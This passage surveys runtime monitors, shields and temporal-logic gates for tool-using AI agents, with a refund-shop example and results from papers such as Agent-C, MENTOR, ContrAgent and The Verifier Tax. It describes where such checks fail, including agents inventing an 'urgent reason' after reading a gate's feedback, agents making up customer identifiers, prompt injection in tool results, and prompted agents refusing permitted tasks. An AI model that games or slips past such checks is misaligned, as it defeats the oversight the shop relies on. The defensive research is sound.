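Current models do far better than those tested in 2024. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on about 60 Planetarium problems. It got 93% right in meaning, and 98% when the prompt included a solved example. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 27% and 42%. These problems were on average smaller than most in the full benchmark, so the comparison with 2024 is rough. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) found that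 six models each translated over 92% of video game testers' informal goals correctly. The old range, which measured translation into PDDL and not temporal logic, is no longer a fair summary even for PDDL.

Rosa and colleagues also used a language model as a critic, to compare each result with the original description. They inspected 24 cases by hand, and the critic's verdict matched theirs in 13, barely better than chance. The critic was GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model might be more useful.

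*Natural Synthesis*, the paper in which language models wrote controllers as circuits, also has a test that starts from English. Schmitt and colleagues wrote descriptions of 57 difficult specifications and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to formalise them. On average over three runs, the results were as follows:

| Result of formalisation | Specifications, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| no valid syntax after three attempts | 13 |
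| proved equivalent to the hand-written specification | 9 |
| proved not equivalent | 9 |
| equivalence check ran out of time or memory | 26 |

Only 9 of Gemini's 57 formalisations were equivalent to the hand-written specifications, but 30 of the 57 circuits it wrote from its own formalisations provably met those specifications. About 32 did when Gemini worked directly from the English, and 38 did when it started from the correct formal specification. Gemini evidently interpreted many descriptions correctly but could not express them in the required format. Some of the non-equivalent formulas may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous descriptions.

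Checking still requires a formula, and a wrong one gives false assurance. About 34 circuits passed the model checker against Gemini's own formalisation, but only about 26 of those also passed against the hand-written specification. The other eight or so either violated the hand-written specification or were too hard to check against it, and an engineer without that specification would have seen only that all 34 passed.

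### What the checks can catch

Specification patterns are formulas that experts have prepared for common kinds of rule, such as "A never happens", "A comes before B" and "B follows every A". The author picks a pattern and fills in the propositions. FRET, a requirements tool, similarly lets users write in a restricted form of English and generates the temporal formula from it. This prevents a missing "always" or a reversed implication. However, all three of the shop's approval formulas are versions of "approval comes before refund", so a pattern helps the author choose between them only if it requires further details, such as whether the approval has to be for the same order.

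Example traces get at that choice directly. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a program that finds an LTLf formula by asking the author about examples:

1. The author labels a few traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with those labels, and takes one of the shortest as its hypothesis.
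3. It picks a rival formula and constructs a trace on which the two disagree.
4. The author labels that trace, and the program discards every formula that gives the wrong answer.
5. This continues until the program can no longer tell any remaining formula apart from the hypothesis.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point the program's hypothesis is only that a delivery eventually follows each pickup. The program shows the user the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which fits the hypothesis but breaks the rule. The user rejects it, which rules out the hypothesis. After 16 labelled traces, the program has found the right formula without showing the user any logic.

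In tests on 36 target formulas, the program always found the right one when it compared all rival formulas. After ten initial labelled traces, it needed about six questions on average, even with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. But the tests used a simulated user that never mislabelled a trace. The guarantee also holds only if the right formula is among the candidates. This matters for the shop because plain LTLf has no order numbers. When asked to label "approve, refund, refund", the manager could only answer that it depends on the orders.

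Siu and colleagues also recommend showing people example executions and asking them to choose between several specifications, so that they can't just approve the only one offered. Bayat and colleagues have software that turns the finished formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it, but they have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way.

A consistency check finds contradictions like the one between the three departments' rules on refunds and closed cases. A vacuity check finds rules that hold only because their condition never occurs. Suppose the developers rename the refund tool and forget to update the labelling function. The proposition `refund` is then never true, so every session satisfies `G(refund → O approved)`. A program can detect this by replacing `O approved` with "false" and running the monitor again on a month of sessions. If every session still passes,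 either the labelling is broken or there were no refunds that month.

Model checking can show that a formula is too strict, as well as that a workflow is faulty. If the formula requires approval immediately before a refund, but the agent's workflow is "approve, look up, refund", the checker reports a violation and the engineer sees that the formula is wrong. If a formula is too loose, every run passes, so no violation alerts the engineer to the mistake.

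| Check | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| patterns | misuse of the operators | the wrong choice of pattern |
| example traces | a formula that is too strict or too loose | distinctions that the propositions leave out |
| consistency | rules that no session can satisfy together | a wrong rule that some session satisfies |
| vacuity | a rule that never comes into play | a wrong rule that does |
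| model checking | a formula that rejects normal runs | a formula that accepts too much |

All of these tools work on rules that somebody has already written. If the shop never thought to require that refunds go back to the card that paid, an agent can send the money anywhere without violating any formula. Reviewing past incidents and suspicious sessions that passed every rule is a better way to find missing rules than any logic tool.

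### Exceptions, conflicts and changing tools

A company's policy manual may contain dozens or hundreds of rules. If a model translated forty of them into formulas with GPT 5.2's first-attempt accuracy of 83%, about seven of the formulas would be wrong, and the company would not know which ones.

Exceptions make the rules hard to keep separate. Suppose the manual permits refunds only within 30 days, which becomes `G(refund → recent)`, and a later paragraph allows refunds on defective goods at any time. Adding an LTL formula can only rule out more traces, so the shop cannot add the exception as a separate formula. It has to change the existing one to `G(refund → (recent ∨ defective))`. A year later, somebody adds that gift cards are never refundable. A human reader might give priority to the newer or the more specific rule, but formulas joined by "and" have no such priority, so somebody has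 to decide whether the new rule covers defective gift cards.

Tools also change. If the developers let the agent issue store credit, the labelling function may not count it as a refund. The agent can then issue credit that nobody approved without violating the approval rule. Newcomb and Ochoa found that models often tie propositions too closely to the wording of one requirement, which makes the propositions hard to reuse across a larger set of rules. If a shop has forty formulas that use four slightly different definitions of "refund", someone has to find and update all four when a tool changes.

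As in ordinary software practice, the shop can keep a file of labelled sessions, including the ones about orders A and B, and run every new version of the rules and labels against them. When somebody edits a propositional formula, a tool can also construct a session on which the old and new versions disagree, as Roy and Huang's program does for rivals. The person responsible for the policy then judges one concrete case rather than a formula. But this takes continuing work, and a small team with a single agent may reasonably decide it isn't worth it.

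### Is a written prompt any better?

One objection to formal rules is that they settle questions that ought to stay open. Managers may disagree about whether approval for one item covers the whole order. An engineer who has to write a formula will pick an answer, perhaps without noticing the question, and the software will apply it to every customer. Companies also use vague words such as "promptly" and "reasonable" on purpose, so that staff can take the circumstances into account. If the shop defines "promptly" as within 24 hours, a confirmation sent after 25 hours violates the rule even if the mail server was down.

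The reply is that a prompt doesn't avoid these choices. A model that reads "get approval before a refund" also has to decide whether approval for order A covers order B. It decides again in each session, possibly differently, and nobody has to record which reading it chose. A prompt can also contain contradictory rules without producing an error message. With formulas, the shop can run two three-step sessions and see the disagreement before it deploys the agent.

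This reply is valid but incomplete. When the rule is badly written, a language model has the advantage that it can use common sense to infer that the supervisor meant only order A. A monitor with the "some approval" formula will let the refund on order B through every time, and an attacker who discovers this can rely on it. Teams can also test prompts on example sessions, though they need many runs to find out how often the model departs from its usual reading.

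A formula is therefore most useful where the shop can say exactly what it wants and a mistake costs money, as with refunds on unapproved orders. An instruction to be generous with long-standing customers belongs in the prompt, because the managers could not label the example sessions consistently.

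## What happens when a monitor or shield blocks an action?

Blocking a bad refund protects the shop's money, but the agent still has to solve the customer's problem. Halting a run can enforce only safety properties, the rules that forbid something. If a rule requires an action, such as releasing a lock, the software has to intervene before it is too late and may have to guide the agent to the missing step. If engineers can describe how the tools may fail, a shield can guarantee that the rule can still be satisfied. Whether the agent then finishes its task depends on how capable it is and how much information it gets with the refusal.

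### What halting a run can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program and can only stop it before a forbidden step. Such a mechanism doesn't know what the program would have done next. This has two consequences:

- The program might end at any moment, so the mechanism cannot let an unacceptable run continue in the hope that a later step will repair it. An acceptable run has to be acceptable at every step along the way.
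- The mechanism has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violation has to be certain by some finite point.

Only safety properties meet both conditions. The shop's approval rule meets them because a session that stops just before an unapproved refund has broken no rule. The confirmation rule does not, because if the mechanism halts the agent after a refund, the customer never gets the email.

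Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. A mechanism can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting.

Adding a deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties, but halting does not always help with those either. Suppose a confirmation must follow a refund within three of the agent's steps. Halting the agent after two steps technically satisfies this, since the agent never takes a third step, but the customer gets no confirmation. LTLf would count this as a violation because it evaluates the complete session. If the deadline is instead 24 hours, halting does not prevent a violation, because time keeps passing.

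Schneider also considered notifying the program of its mistake so that it could try another step, as an agent can when it receives an error message instead of a tool result. This does not make more rules enforceable. If the mechanism must always notify and may never halt the program, fewer rules are enforceable, because some rules can leave a program with no acceptable next step.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

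A mechanism that can edit the sequence of actions is more powerful. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies "edit automata", which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert one it did not. An edit automaton can store an action and report to the program that the action succeeded. Once the stored actions form an acceptable sequence, the automaton carries them all out. Databases treat transactions similarly.

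The shop could enforce its confirmation rule by having the software hold each refund until the agent also submitted the confirmation email, then execute both. If the agent never submitted the email, neither action would take place.

For programs that always end, as agent sessions do, edit automata can enforce every rule that software can check and that an empty run satisfies. Enforcement is harder for programs that run forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With two or more resources, the program can always open another before closing the one still open, so there may never be a moment when everything is closed and the automaton can safely release the actions it has stored.

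The theory is therefore favourable to agents, but it assumes that the mechanism can make an action appear to have happened. A language model usually needs the result of one call before it can write the next. If the confirmation has to quote a reference number from the payment system, the mechanism can't supply that number without issuing the refund. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about a program that sends an email and then acts on the reply.

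Inserting actions is easier when their content is fixed. The shop's software could send a standard confirmation with the order number and the amount, but it would have to call a language model to write a personal apology.

### Looking ahead with a shield

A shield lets a permitted action take effect at once. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) notes that a shield, unlike edit automata in general, must respond immediately and interfere only when necessary.

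*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for hardware, which often can't stop or wait. A traffic light has to show something at every moment. In the paper's example, a highway crosses a farm road, and the lights must follow three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. The shield changes the controller's output only when these rules require it. The controller may have timers, sensors and a traffic-optimising algorithm that nobody can verify, but the tool that builds the shield needs only the rules. Shields are attractive for language models for the same reason, since nobody can verify those models either.

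Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The construction has four steps:

1. Combine the automaton for the rule with a second automaton that describes how the environment may behave.
2. Treat each pair of states as a position in a game between the agent and its environment, as in synthesis.
3. Remove the positions where the agent has broken the rule. Then remove every position from which the environment can force the game into a removed one, and repeat until nothing changes.
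4. Permit an action only if it leads to one of the remaining positions.

Those remaining positions are the winning region W. If g is the current position, l the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) the position after action a, the shield permits the set

`{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}`

Their example is a tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds one or two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks any attempt to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank is still within its limit, but three seconds at full inflow with no outflow would bring it to 100.

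### A lock that might not open

The same calculation works for tool calls. Suppose an agent must lock a shared price list before editing it and release the lock before the session ends. Each session has five calls, and the release call can fail at most once. The rule is `G(lock → F released)`, where `released` is true only when a release succeeds.

An ordinary monitor allows an action if at least one continuation would keep the rule. It therefore lets the agent lock the price list at call 4, since a release at call 5 might succeed. If that release fails, the session ends with everyone else locked out of the list. The monitor blocks the lock only at call 5, when no call remains for the release.

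The shield starts from the end and works backwards. The table covers the positions in which the agent holds the lock.

| Calls left | No release has failed yet | One release has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lost | lost |
| 1 | lost, because the release may fail | safe, because the release must now work |
| 2 or more | safe, because there is time for a second try | safe |

The shield allows locking only up to call 3, unless an earlier release in the session has already failed. Locking at call 3 is safe because it leaves two calls, but locking at call 4 leaves only one, which is a lost position.

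It also restricts how the agent uses the lock. When two calls are left and there has been no failure so far, it permits only the release. An agent that locks the list at call 3 must therefore release it at call 4 without editing anything. To make one edit, the agent has to lock the list at call 2.

All of this depends on the assumption that at most one release fails per session. If the release could fail any number of times, no position with the lock held would be safe, and the shield would never allow locking. If two releases do fail in one session, the guarantee no longer holds, as is also true for a synthesised controller.

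Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields usually assume knowledge of the environment that is rarely available. Their shield uses ranges of probabilities and requires the rule to hold with a chosen probability in the worst case. If each release fails at most 5% of the time, independently of the others, locking at call 4 has a risk of up to 5%, and locking at call 3 has a risk of up to 0.25%. A shop that tolerates a 1% risk would again stop at call 3.

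*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) points out that a shield that always halts the agent passes every safety test but is useless. The paper's algorithm withdraws permissions one at a time until the risk is low enough, each time choosing the permission whose removal adds the most safety relative to the autonomy lost, but it does not guarantee the least restrictive result.

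Separate shields can miss conflicts between rules, just as separate monitors can. At call 4, the lock shield may permit only the release while a shield for a different rule permits only an email, which leaves the agent with no action that both shields permit.

### Does blocking really prevent the effect?

These guarantees don't help if the blocked refund still goes through. Ferrando proves in the AgenticRV paper that a gate prevents violations if four conditions hold.

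| Condition | How it could fail in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| every effect passes through a gate | the agent can also pay from a command line |
| the gate handles one action at a time and knows which effects have already occurred | the gate checks two refunds against one approval at the same moment, and both pass |
| a mandatory gate, which answers before the call runs, rejects every call that would break the rule | the monitor runs in the background and answers too late |
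| a rejection, or a failure of the gate, really stops the call | the monitor times out and the software lets the call through |

A short induction proves that the history of effects never breaks the rule. An empty history doesn't break it, a blocked call adds nothing to the history, and a call that passes the gate doesn't break the rule.

Ferrando also distinguishes a rejected attempt from a completed effect. If a monitor reads a log of attempts and checks `G ¬unapproved_request`, a single request for an unapproved refund makes the formula permanently false, even though the gate stopped the payment. If the shop blocks calls whenever the monitor reports a violation, it will block every later call in that session, including the refund that the supervisor approves a minute later.

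The shop may sometimes want that, for example when the attempt looks like an attack. Otherwise it needs a gate that checks each new call against the effects that actually occurred, and a separate record of attempts for auditors. Resetting the monitor after every rejection would be a mistake, because it erases earlier approvals, as TRAC's restarts do. In Ferrando's scripted tests, the gate blocked a report containing a secret and then let a clean report through in the same session.

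### Replacing the call or asking for another

After a monitor or shield blocks an action, something else has to happen. When there are few possible actions, the shield can choose a replacement itself. The traffic light has four possible outputs, and SafeTap's shield for a walking robot could substitute one string of 17 bits for another. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its preferred actions so the shield can pick the first safe one.

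Tool calls have free arguments, which makes it much harder to replace a blocked action. If the agent proposes a $50 refund and the cap is $42, a refund of $42, a refund of one cent, a referral to the supervisor and no refund at all would each satisfy the rule. The rule provides no basis for choosing among them. For an email that reveals a secret, there isn't even a list of alternatives. In most cases the decision has to go back to the language model.

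The simplest method is to refuse the call without explanation, but the agent may then propose it again. Another is to resample, which means asking the model again with the same prompt. This works if the model is reasonably likely to choose a different call. If it picks the forbidden call 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten independent attempts will all be forbidden. A model with randomness switched off will normally give the same answer every time.

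*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) can intervene during sampling by setting the probability of forbidden tool names to zero while the model writes a tool call. This requires access to the model's token probabilities. The method also restricts each argument separately, so a forbidden combination can still appear, and the software must also check the finished call.

Reprompting returns the reason for the refusal to the model. *ToolSafe* (2026), for example, has a guard model that analyses each proposed call and passes feedback to the agent. This takes more computation, but the agent can use the feedback to choose its next action. The drawback is that the reason also reveals what evidence the gate requires. Anand and colleagues found that travel agents often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class. An agent that has just read "business class requires an urgent reason" has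 even more opportunity to do so. The gate therefore has to take its evidence from a source the agent can't write to.

### Shields for things that must happen

An agent may never satisfy a liveness rule if its shield only keeps it out of lost positions. Suppose the agent must email a customer a confirmation, has no limit on calls, and keeps looking up orders. Each lookup is harmless because the agent could still send the email afterwards. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) permits exactly the moves that stay in the winning region. That keeps a goal achievable but does not by itself make the agent pursue it. *Runtime Consultants* (2025) describes shield synthesis as fundamentally limited to safety properties.

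A call limit solves the problem, as in the lock example, but the shield then waits until the last possible moment and forces the agent to act. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a gentler method for robots. A synthesis tool marks which moves in the game are unsafe and which make progress towards the goal. The robot's learned policy assigns a probability to every move, and the shield raises the probability of the moves that make progress. An operator can adjust the strength of this effect while the robot is running, for example to send the robot to the charger urgently when its battery is low. The tool needs a list of each move's possible outcomes, but not their probabilities.

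MENTOR adapts this to language model agents. Claude Opus 5 translates a company's manual into temporal formulas and separate constraints on call arguments, and a tool turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. In the paper's example, an agent must check the distance before booking a trip. If it tries to book a train first, the software blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check with the two cities already filled in. When an argument breaks a rule, a solver looks for a permitted value, such as economy class. If the agent tries to finish without having booked anything, the software blocks the attempt and lists what remains to be done. It keeps doing this until the agent reaches a limit on calls.

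Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted those in which all five runs succeeded.

| Agent | Domain | No shield | MENTOR with advice in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | retail | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | airline | 55% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 | bank | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 | bank | 82% | 90% |

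Most standard errors are between four and eight points, so the smaller gains may be noise. The weakest agent gained the most here. In the bank tests, the written advice worked better than changing token probabilities, which brought Llama 3.1 to only 43%. On another benchmark, Llama 3.1 often failed to follow the advice, and changing the probabilities helped it more.

One comparison comes close to separating the effect of guidance from that of blocking. Anand and colleagues gave AgentSpec rules produced by MENTOR's translation. The open model Gemma 4 succeeded in 16% of the retail tasks with no guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. Agents under the systems without guidance often repeated the same blocked call. But AgentSpec labelled the text using keywords, while MENTOR used a language model, so guidance may not explain the whole difference. The retail and airline tasks also come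 from a benchmark by the same research group.

MENTOR controls only tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it does not suit tasks that require interacting with people. That excludes much of customer service, including the refund shop as described so far.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a much bleaker result in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 customer service episodes from τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and three agent designs. In one design the model acted alone. In the other two, the same model also served as planner and verifier, and the verifier could reject each action and explain why. Only one of these verifiers received the domain's policy rules. After a rejection the agent could revise its proposal, but if the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the software executed the third anyway.

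The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of episodes completed the task without any violation. Sah and colleagues report that agents recovered from an intervention, meaning they still completed the task, roughly 0% to 21% of the time.

| Model and domain | Task done, no verifier | Task done, verifier with rules | Done without violation, no verifier | Done without violation, verifier with rules |
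|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The table shows that the verifier did not cause the low rates of safe success, which were already close to zero without it. In the two designs with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of the episodes that had a rejection but no tool error, and 21.3% of those that had neither, which is the right baseline for the recovery figures. These agents failed about four tasks in five whether or not anything blocked them. The zero for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is based on only three episodes.

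Accepting by default is an alarming design because it breaks Ferrando's fourth condition, but it had little effect on the results. It happened in just 28 episodes, and only one of those succeeded.

A larger problem was that the models made up identifiers. In one episode, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. By the paper's own breakdown, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes contained a violation of this kind. Even if every episode without a verifier contained one, at least 90% of the episodes with a verifier must have contained one too. That is hard to reconcile with the 94% interception rate that Sah and colleagues report for the same model and domain.

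A formal monitor could catch this violation easily. The rule is

`∀x G(use(x) → O received(x))`

where `received(x)` is true when the customer or a tool supplies the identifier x. Sah and colleagues recommend a similar check in ordinary code. A compiled monitor would also avoid most of the "tax" in the title. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, because a language model did the planning and checking at every step.

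The study therefore provides little evidence about how well formal monitors work, but it points to a problem they share. A perfect monitor in place of the verifier would have stopped nearly all of the episodes that succeeded by breaking a rule. Most of those episodes would then have failed, because these small models rarely found a permitted way to finish. More capable agents may do better, and enforcement need not lower their success rate. MENTOR raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini, and Agent-C, another system that enforces temporal rules on tool calls, raised it for some of the models it was tested with.

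## How well do recent systems that combine temporal rules with language models work?

In published tests, recent systems stop almost every tool call that would break their temporal rules, and the agents usually complete about as many tasks as before, or more. The tests cover agents with short, fixed lists of tools, and most of the rules only concern which call has to come first. A score of 100% means the agent broke none of its written rules, some of which are looser than the policy behind them. The language model still chooses the actions, so these systems use monitors and gates rather than synthesised controllers.

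### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which takes rules written in its own small language. A "before" rule makes a call to one tool depend on an earlier call to another, and an "after" rule requires a later call. Both can compare the arguments of the two calls. The language covers first-order LTL without the operator "next", so it cannot require one call to follow another immediately.

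The main tests use τ-bench, the benchmark of retail and airline customer service. Its retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. One of the Agent-C rules for this, slightly simplified, is

```
before( get_order_details(order x),
        find_user_id_by_email(any address),
        the lookup found a user, order x exists,
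        and that user owns order x )
```

The first line names the restricted call, the second names the call that must come earlier, and the rest is the condition linking them. In the notation of the refund shop, this is `∀x G(details(x) → O owner_found(x))`. The rule stops the agent from reading an order before identifying anyone, and from showing an identified customer someone else's order. The trace might not contain the owner's name, so the tool's developers supply a function that looks it up in the shop's database. As printed, the rule accepts only identification by email. A shop that also accepts name and postcode has to add that option to the rule.

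Agent-C checks each call in four steps:

1. The model writes a tool name and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic.
3. A solver searches for some continuation of the trace that satisfies all the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another.

If the solver has no answer after two minutes, the published algorithm rejects the call, so a slow check causes a delay but does not let a violation through. After too many rejected attempts, the model receives an error message.

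With open models, Agent-C can delete just the rejected text and make the model less likely to repeat it. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to send them the whole prompt again. On retail tasks, the small open model Qwen3-8B wasted about 18 tokens per run on rejected text with deletion and 257 with repeated prompting. Its task success was 42% with deletion and 37% without it.

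Agent-C only allows or blocks the agent's calls, so it cannot add a missing one. If the agent makes the first call in an "after" rule but stops before making the second, Agent-C ends the session with an error.

| Model | Conformance, no guard | Conformance, Agent-C | Task success, no guard | Task success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 66.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

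The success figures come from the ICLR 2026 conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* and match the detailed results in the full paper. The full paper's abstract gives higher figures that do not match those results, with success rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Either way, the gain is small. It amounts to about five more tasks out of 165 for each model.

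The conformance figures mix 165 ordinary tasks with 34 adversarial ones, in which the simulated customer tries to get the agent to break a rule. Both unguarded models followed the rules about 86% of the time on the ordinary tasks, but on the adversarial ones GPT-5 did so about 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only about 35%. So the gate was most useful on the adversarial tasks, at least for Claude.

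Weaker models gained much more. Qwen3-8B completed 11% of the retail tasks without a violation when it had no guard and 42% with Agent-C. This is much better than in *The Verifier Tax*, where small models rarely found a permitted way to finish. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies for AgentSpec, the rule system without temporal operators. With the larger Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84% conformance and 37% success in retail, while Agent-C reached 100% and 53%. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher success, 39% against 36%. AgentSpec might have done better with rules written by one of its developers.

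With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guard. Tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no guard, although this may be partly because the agent continued with tasks it would otherwise have ended early.

### What a score of 100% covers

Another τ-bench policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. The unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, even though its prompt contained the policy. Agent-C blocked the refund with this condition:

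`same_method(order, payment) ∨ contains(payment, "gift_card")`

Kamath and colleagues call the translation faithful, but it is slightly too loose. It checks that the payment method has "gift_card" in its name but not that the card already belongs to the customer, so a refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy it. The refund tool may well reject such a card, but if it didn't, the conformance score would not reflect the problem.

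A second gap is that Agent-C cannot check what the customer agrees to in conversation, although some τ-bench rules require the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the customer's approval in the trace. The agent decides when to call this tool, so if it misreads "let me think about it" as a yes and calls `action_confirmed`, every later check for confirmation passes. Agent-C thus guarantees that the agent has recorded a confirmation before making a change, but not that the customer has given one.

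Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the English policy. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42% success on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the hand-written rules. The model's rules differed from the hand-written ones and tended to include redundant checks. This result is encouraging, and it contrasts with the error rates of a sixth to a half in tests of translation into LTL. One reason may be that "before" and "after" are easier to use correctly than nested temporal operators. But the test covered only one policy and one agent, with no adversarial customers, so a missing rule could easily have gone unnoticed.

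### One rule library for blocking and scoring

ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system for running LTLf rules by formula progression, has the widest set of tests. Two of its three authors have a commercial interest in the results because they work at Sponsio Labs, a company whose open-source software for enforcing agent rules was the starting point for ContrAgent's code.

Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption is what the environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data from the shop's policy service. The guarantee is what the agent must then do, such as keep refunds within the authorised limit. ContrAgent monitors the two separately, so readers of its report can tell whether the agent refunded too much or the policy service failed. It also keeps counters outside the formula, which makes rules like "at most two transfers" easy to write.

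| Benchmark | Kind of test | Comparison | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | live agent, 280 tasks | no guard: 91% success, 32% safety | 90% success, 98% safety |
| AgentDojo | replay of recorded runs, 22 models | no guard: 18.0% of attacks succeed | 5.3% succeed |
| R-Judge | scoring of 571 records | GPT-4o as judge: F1 of 74.4% | F1 of 91.8% |
| τ²-bench | scoring of 4,464 recorded runs | share of tasks with the right outcome | share that also followed every rule |

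**SOPBench** is the only one of the four in which agents had to react to a blocked call. It gives an agent an operating procedure for a setting such as a bank or a library. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that the agent refuses or the guard blocks. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. Putting the procedure in its prompt raised safety to 94% but lowered success to 64%, because the agent refused too much. Using a second model to judge each call resulted in 98% safety but only 24% success.

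The prompt worked worst for long procedures. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all. A current model would probably handle a long prompt better. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent kept it at 98%. But success under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a gate does not make an agent more capable.

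The 98% may not hold more widely. Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts over recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models and caught only about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs, and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. If the live gate had caught only 55% of the violations, safety would have been about 69%. The live test used 40 tasks per domain, and the recorded runs may include more tasks that need rules the library lacks. Missing rules seem to be the main cause of the missed violations, since correcting the most influential label raised detection only from 75.1% to 75.4%. False alarms were rare, occurring in fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

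For **AgentDojo**, where attackers plant instructions in tool results, the contracts block an action if its target came from a tool result, was never mentioned by the user, and is not on a list of legitimate targets. Xiao and colleagues took that list partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions. A deployed system would not have those solutions, so 5.3% is probably optimistic. They also report 1.7% for contracts learned from the recorded attacks, but they tested these contracts on the same attacks. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call, but instead, for example, distracted the agent or changed what it wrote to the user.

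The **R-Judge** result is surprising, because Kekatos and colleagues' five generic rules flagged under a quarter of the unsafe records in the same benchmark. ContrAgent found 87% of them, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its seven contracts come from R-Judge's own list of risk types, which helps. According to Xiao and colleagues, the rule that matters most requires a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. They print it as

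`((¬send) U reconfirm) ∨ G ¬send`

This formula has the same form as the shop's "some approval" rule, and it does not mention untrusted content. Taken literally, it blocks every send before the first reconfirmation, even if the agent has read nothing suspicious. After that it permits every send, including one that follows a new untrusted email. The running system may use further conditions, but the formula again shows how easily a rule can fail to match its English description.

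τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, normally scores only whether the database ends up in the right state. ContrAgent added 37 rules from the written policies. Claude 3.7 got the right outcome in all four attempts on 60% of the retail tasks, 36% of the airline tasks and 25% of the telecom tasks. When all four attempts also had to be free of rule violations, the share was 0% in all three domains.

That zero comes from a single rule in the policies, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in at least 97% of its successful runs. Without this rule, which does not concern the order of events, the shares are 59%, 26% and 19%. Some other violations do concern order. In 46% of its successful telecom runs, OpenAI's o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

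ContrAgent's checks are fast. On a laptop, the median time per call was 0.10 milliseconds for SOPBench, with 38 to 65 contracts loaded, and 0.59 milliseconds for τ²-bench. The slowest 1% of τ²-bench calls took about 1.4 milliseconds. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to the median SOPBench task, which otherwise took about two seconds. Nearly all of that increase must come from something other than checking, such as the agent's retries.

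### Rules as a training reward

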